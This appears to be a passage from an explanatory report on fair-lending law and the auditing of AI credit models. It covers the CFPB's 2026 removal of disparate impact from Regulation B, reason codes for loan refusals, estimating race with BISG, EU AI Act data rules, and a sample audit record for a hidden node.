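The main US law on discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. For almost 50 years, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, to apply to credit. In April 2026, the CFPB's final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test, effective in July.

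The CFPB argues that ECOA prohibits only discrimination "on the basis of" a trait, whereas laws that allow disparate-impact claims also refer to effects. The Fair Housing Act, for instance, includes the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". Opponents replied that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed the effects test, and that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The CFPB accepts that the reports support the test but gives more weight to the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

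It may still have to if a court overturns the change. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29 to overturn it, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second suit against the rule.

Disparate-impact claims also remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under state laws, because the new rule affects neither, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law-firm blog. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders are suing to block (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Federal agencies are unlikely to bring such cases for now. The Federal Trade Commission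 has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). But lenders that offer mortgages or lend in a state with such a rule still have a legal reason to measure their fairness gaps.

Evidence about a feature could matter in a disparate-impact case under the old wording of Regulation B. A practice with unequal effects was lawful if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with less unequal effects. In the imaginary town, forbidding the combined node made the scores less accurate without reducing the gap, so it would not have counted as such an alternative, though a different model might have.

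The ban on disparate treatment still applies to every lender. Under the new commentary, neutral criteria that work as proxies are unlawful only if somebody designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". Training produced the node in the town without anyone intending it. The case is harder if the lender knows from the audit that the node is active seven times as often for group A and still keeps it.

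In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court defined a discriminatory purpose as acting because of the harm to a group, not merely knowing about it. If courts read ECOA the same way, a lender that knows a node harms a group could probably still keep it because it predicts default. This defence would be much weaker if the lender had found that the node added nothing to its predictions.

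The commentary also prohibits using any protected attribute except age as a variable in a credit-scoring system. It is unclear whether a hidden node that reconstructs race counts as a "variable". The wording suits scorecards, where people choose every variable.

### Three or four reasons for a refusal

US lenders must give refused applicants the specific main reasons, or tell them how to ask for them. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The 2026 changes to the regulation left this duty in place. The CFPB's summary of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notices of refusal among its topics.

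FICO designed a network in 2025 to produce such reasons. Each hidden node has only two inputs, as in FICO's pruning method. Nalborski multiplies each input by its weight and sorts each result into one of three ranges: low, typical or high. This gives 3² = 9 combinations for each node, few enough for a person to write a reason for every one, whereas six inputs would give 3⁶ = 729. For a node that combines the number of debts in collection with the age of the credit history, one reason is "High # of collections >= $500 and low credit age". If the two inputs push in opposite directions, the reason depends on which is stronger.

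A network with many such nodes could still produce too many reasons for one applicant. FICO therefore multiplies each node's activation by its outgoing weight and ranks the nodes by the size of the result, ignoring its sign. Training favours the top three or four nodes so that, according to Nalborski and Zoldi, only a few need to contribute to any decision. When the lender refuses an applicant, the software looks up the written reasons for those nodes.

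Nalborski's own example shows how this could go wrong. Six nodes contribute 1.2, 2.3, 0.2, −0.9, −3.2 and 0.1 to a score. Ignoring sign, the three largest are −3.2, 2.3 and 1.2, which make up 85% of the total (6.7 of 7.9). But these three add up to +0.3 and all six add up to −0.3, so the nodes left out of the explanation change the sign of the score. Ranking by size can also select the wrong kind of reason. If positive contributions raise the predicted risk, the node at −3.2 counted in the applicant's favour and cannot explain a refusal. A lender using this design should rank only the contributions that made the score worse, and check how often the top few alone would have led to the same decision.

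### Testing a feature without knowing applicants' race

An auditor needs to know applicants' race to compare a node's activity across racial groups, but Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking about it. As exceptions, mortgage lenders must collect it for monitoring, and any lender may collect it for a self-test of its own compliance. A lender may not use the answers from a self-test to evaluate applications. A separate CFPB rule will require many small-business lenders to collect data on owners' race from January 1, 2028.

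Auditors without such data usually estimate race from names and addresses. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census figures:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means the auditor rescales the results so they add up to 1. In an invented example, 60% of people with a certain surname are in group A and 40% are in group B. One neighbourhood is home to 0.3% of everyone in group A and 0.1% of everyone in group B. The products are 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so someone with this surname in this neighbourhood has an 82% chance of being in group A (0.18/0.22). The method assumes that, within each group, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

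Mistakes in these estimates usually make a feature look less connected with race than it is. Suppose 80% of the people assigned to each group belong to it, and the mistakes are unrelated to whether the node is active. The node from the imaginary town would appear active for 35% of group A (0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.06) and 13% of group B, a difference of 22 points instead of 36. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for this by dividing the unrounded difference by 0.6 (0.8 + 0.8 − 1).

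The correction fails if the mistakes are related to the node, which is likely here because the node and the estimates both depend on the address. As an extreme case, suppose the auditor assigns everyone in the north to group A and everyone else to group B. The node is active for 240 of the 500 northerners and for nobody else, so the apparent difference is 48 points, larger than the true one. Because 70% of the people in each group are assigned correctly, the auditor would divide 48 by 0.4, which increases this to an impossible 120 points.

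A probe trained on estimated racial groups has the same weakness, because it can score well by detecting postcodes, which the lender's network receives as an input. Estimating race from surnames alone would help, because the network never receives a name. The auditor should also compare the estimates with a small voluntary survey.

Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still use such estimates to check their compliance with ECOA. The CFPB declined, saying the answer would be too detailed for a regulation, so its rule neither approves nor prohibits the practice.

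### Bank guidance and frontier-model laws

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance recommends that banks document their models, keep an inventory of them, decide who is responsible for each stage, and have independent experts challenge the models. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to check that a model's design is sound, and these could include an audit of hidden nodes.

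However, the guidance is not enforceable, and it defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, not unfairness to applicants. It also excludes generative AI, so it would cover a large bank's tabular network but not a generative language model that reads loan letters. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other regulators, announces plans to request information on how banks use AI and withdraws guidance from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models.

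California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. They mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require independent audits. None of the laws specifically requires developers to examine hidden features, although a developer could include tests of these features in its framework.

### The EU's AI Act

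EU law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to examine their training and test data for bias and take steps to correct it. Because this duty concerns data, a hidden feature would matter mainly as evidence of a fault in the data. The feature for a user's native language in Claude Opus 4.6 was evidence of such a fault.

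EU law prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, unless a specific exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so an auditor can test for them under the ordinary data-protection rules. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu allows providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data "exceptionally", if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The site's *AI Act Documents* lists appropriate safeguards for people's rights as a further condition.

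The AI Act originally had a similar exception in Article 10(5), which let providers use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and required them to delete the sensitive data afterwards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, later inserted Article 4a. The European Commission had proposed opening the exception to companies that use AI systems as well as those that develop them, and to systems that are not high-risk. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the final law, in force since July 27, 2026, as an extended legal basis that still depends on strict necessity. The EU's data-protection bodies had recommended keeping that condition, according to the National Law Review. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that data-protection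 law otherwise continues to apply.

The condition affects which tests a lender can justify. Karvonen and Marks built the directions for their midpoint edit from invented descriptions of people, so a lender using the same method would not need any real applicant's ethnicity for that step. It would need real ethnicity data to find out whether a node is more active for one ethnic group among its own applicants.

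The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, they start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI inside regulated products, they start on August 2, 2028. A&O Shearman notes that both institutions negotiating the law preferred these fixed dates to the Commission's more conditional timetable.

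### Whether editing a race direction treats people by race

The midpoint edit applies one formula to everybody, and the model never receives a candidate's race. But engineers find the direction by contrasting racial groups, and the size and sign of the change depend on something close to an estimate of the person's race. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this is colour-blind or race-conscious.

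Ho and Xiang (2020) warn in *Affirmative Algorithms* that courts could treat many fairness methods as affirmative action. They point to constitutional cases on university admissions that prohibit fixed numerical weights for race, regardless of the purpose. The CFPB has a related concern that disparate-impact rules may lead lenders to make decisions because of race in order to avoid unequal outcomes. It cites Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven had discarded promotion exam results after seeing how they differed by race. Mortgage lenders make a similar argument against New Jersey's rule.

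Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, replies that courts should ask whether a particular method discriminates before asking whether affirmative-action law can justify it, because a designer can take race into account in many ways and only some of them discriminate. By this reasoning, an engineer who finds that race influences a model and removes that influence has not given either group an advantage. Some of the CFPB's commenters added that a lender can approve one applicant without refusing another.

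Kim's argument is the more convincing one when an edit makes a model treat two otherwise identical applications the same way. It is less convincing if the lender adjusts the edit until approval rates match, or if the edit overcorrects, as Nguyen and Tan's did in admissions. Timing may also matter, because New Haven's candidates had already taken the exam, whereas a lender can adopt an edit before receiving any of the applications it will affect.

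The law is still considerably uncertain. Both articles predate the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, which the CFPB cites. The constitutional cases also directly restrict governments, not private lenders, and no US court appears to have ruled on an edit to a model's activations. A lender that uses such an edit should write down its aim before it sees the results, because that document could later be evidence of its intent.

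### A record for one feature

The same applies to a decision to keep a feature. The table shows what a lender could record about the node in the imaginary town. The model and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Loan model 3.1, only hidden layer, node 7 |
| How the auditor found it | Compared all nodes across groups in December 2026; this difference was larger than the largest one in 999 of 1,000 shuffles |
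| Label | "Lives in the north and has an employment gap" |
| Label score | Correct for all 400 unseen applicants tested, 200 with the node active and 200 without |
| Association with each group | Active for 42% of group A and 6% of group B; 1,000 applicants in each, with race from a voluntary survey |
| Causal effect | Setting the node to zero cuts the gap in average scores from 0.30 to 0.12 and turns 60 refusals into approvals (52 in group A, 8 in group B) |
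| Link with default | Among borrowers with the node active, 48 of 400 in group A and 7 of 60 in group B defaulted, compared with 5% of other borrowers in each group |
| Decision | Keep until the review; staff recheck every refusal that would be an approval without the node |
| Owner | The head of credit models, by name, who can disable the node |
| Alert | Monthly difference between the groups above 42 points |
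| Review date | June 1, 2027, or sooner if the lender retrains the model |

The decision is temporary because the lender needs more repayment records to tell whether the node is similarly accurate for both groups. Borrowers with the node active default more than twice as often as others, so the node seems useful. Their default rates are similar in the two groups, at 12.0% and 11.7%. But group B has only 60 such borrowers, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about −8 to 9 percentage points, and the node could still be much less accurate for one group than for the other.

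The record keeps the label separate from the association with race. "Probably group A" would also describe the node, but if the lender used that label and kept the node, a court might see it as evidence of deliberately using a proxy. Leaving out the association would be worse, because the next auditor would not know why the node mattered. If the groups in the record are estimates, the entry should state the method and its error rate.

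Lenders may be reluctant to keep such records because plaintiffs could obtain them. Regulation B protects the results of some self-tests from disclosure if the lender corrects any likely violations it finds. But the test must produce new information, so a survey asking past applicants about their race might qualify, while an analysis of existing loan files normally would not.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar document for a whole evaluation. An audit card describes who the auditors were, what they evaluated, their methods, their access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others can review the results. Most of the evaluation reports that Staufer, Yang and colleagues examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the auditors' access to the model.

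An audit card has no set place for the details of node 7, and the feature record omits whether the auditor worked for the lender or could see the model's weights. A lender could therefore attach a record for each feature to a single audit card. The card should also list the nodes and groups that the auditor examined without finding anything. Otherwise, a reader who finds no record for religion cannot tell whether the auditor tested for it.
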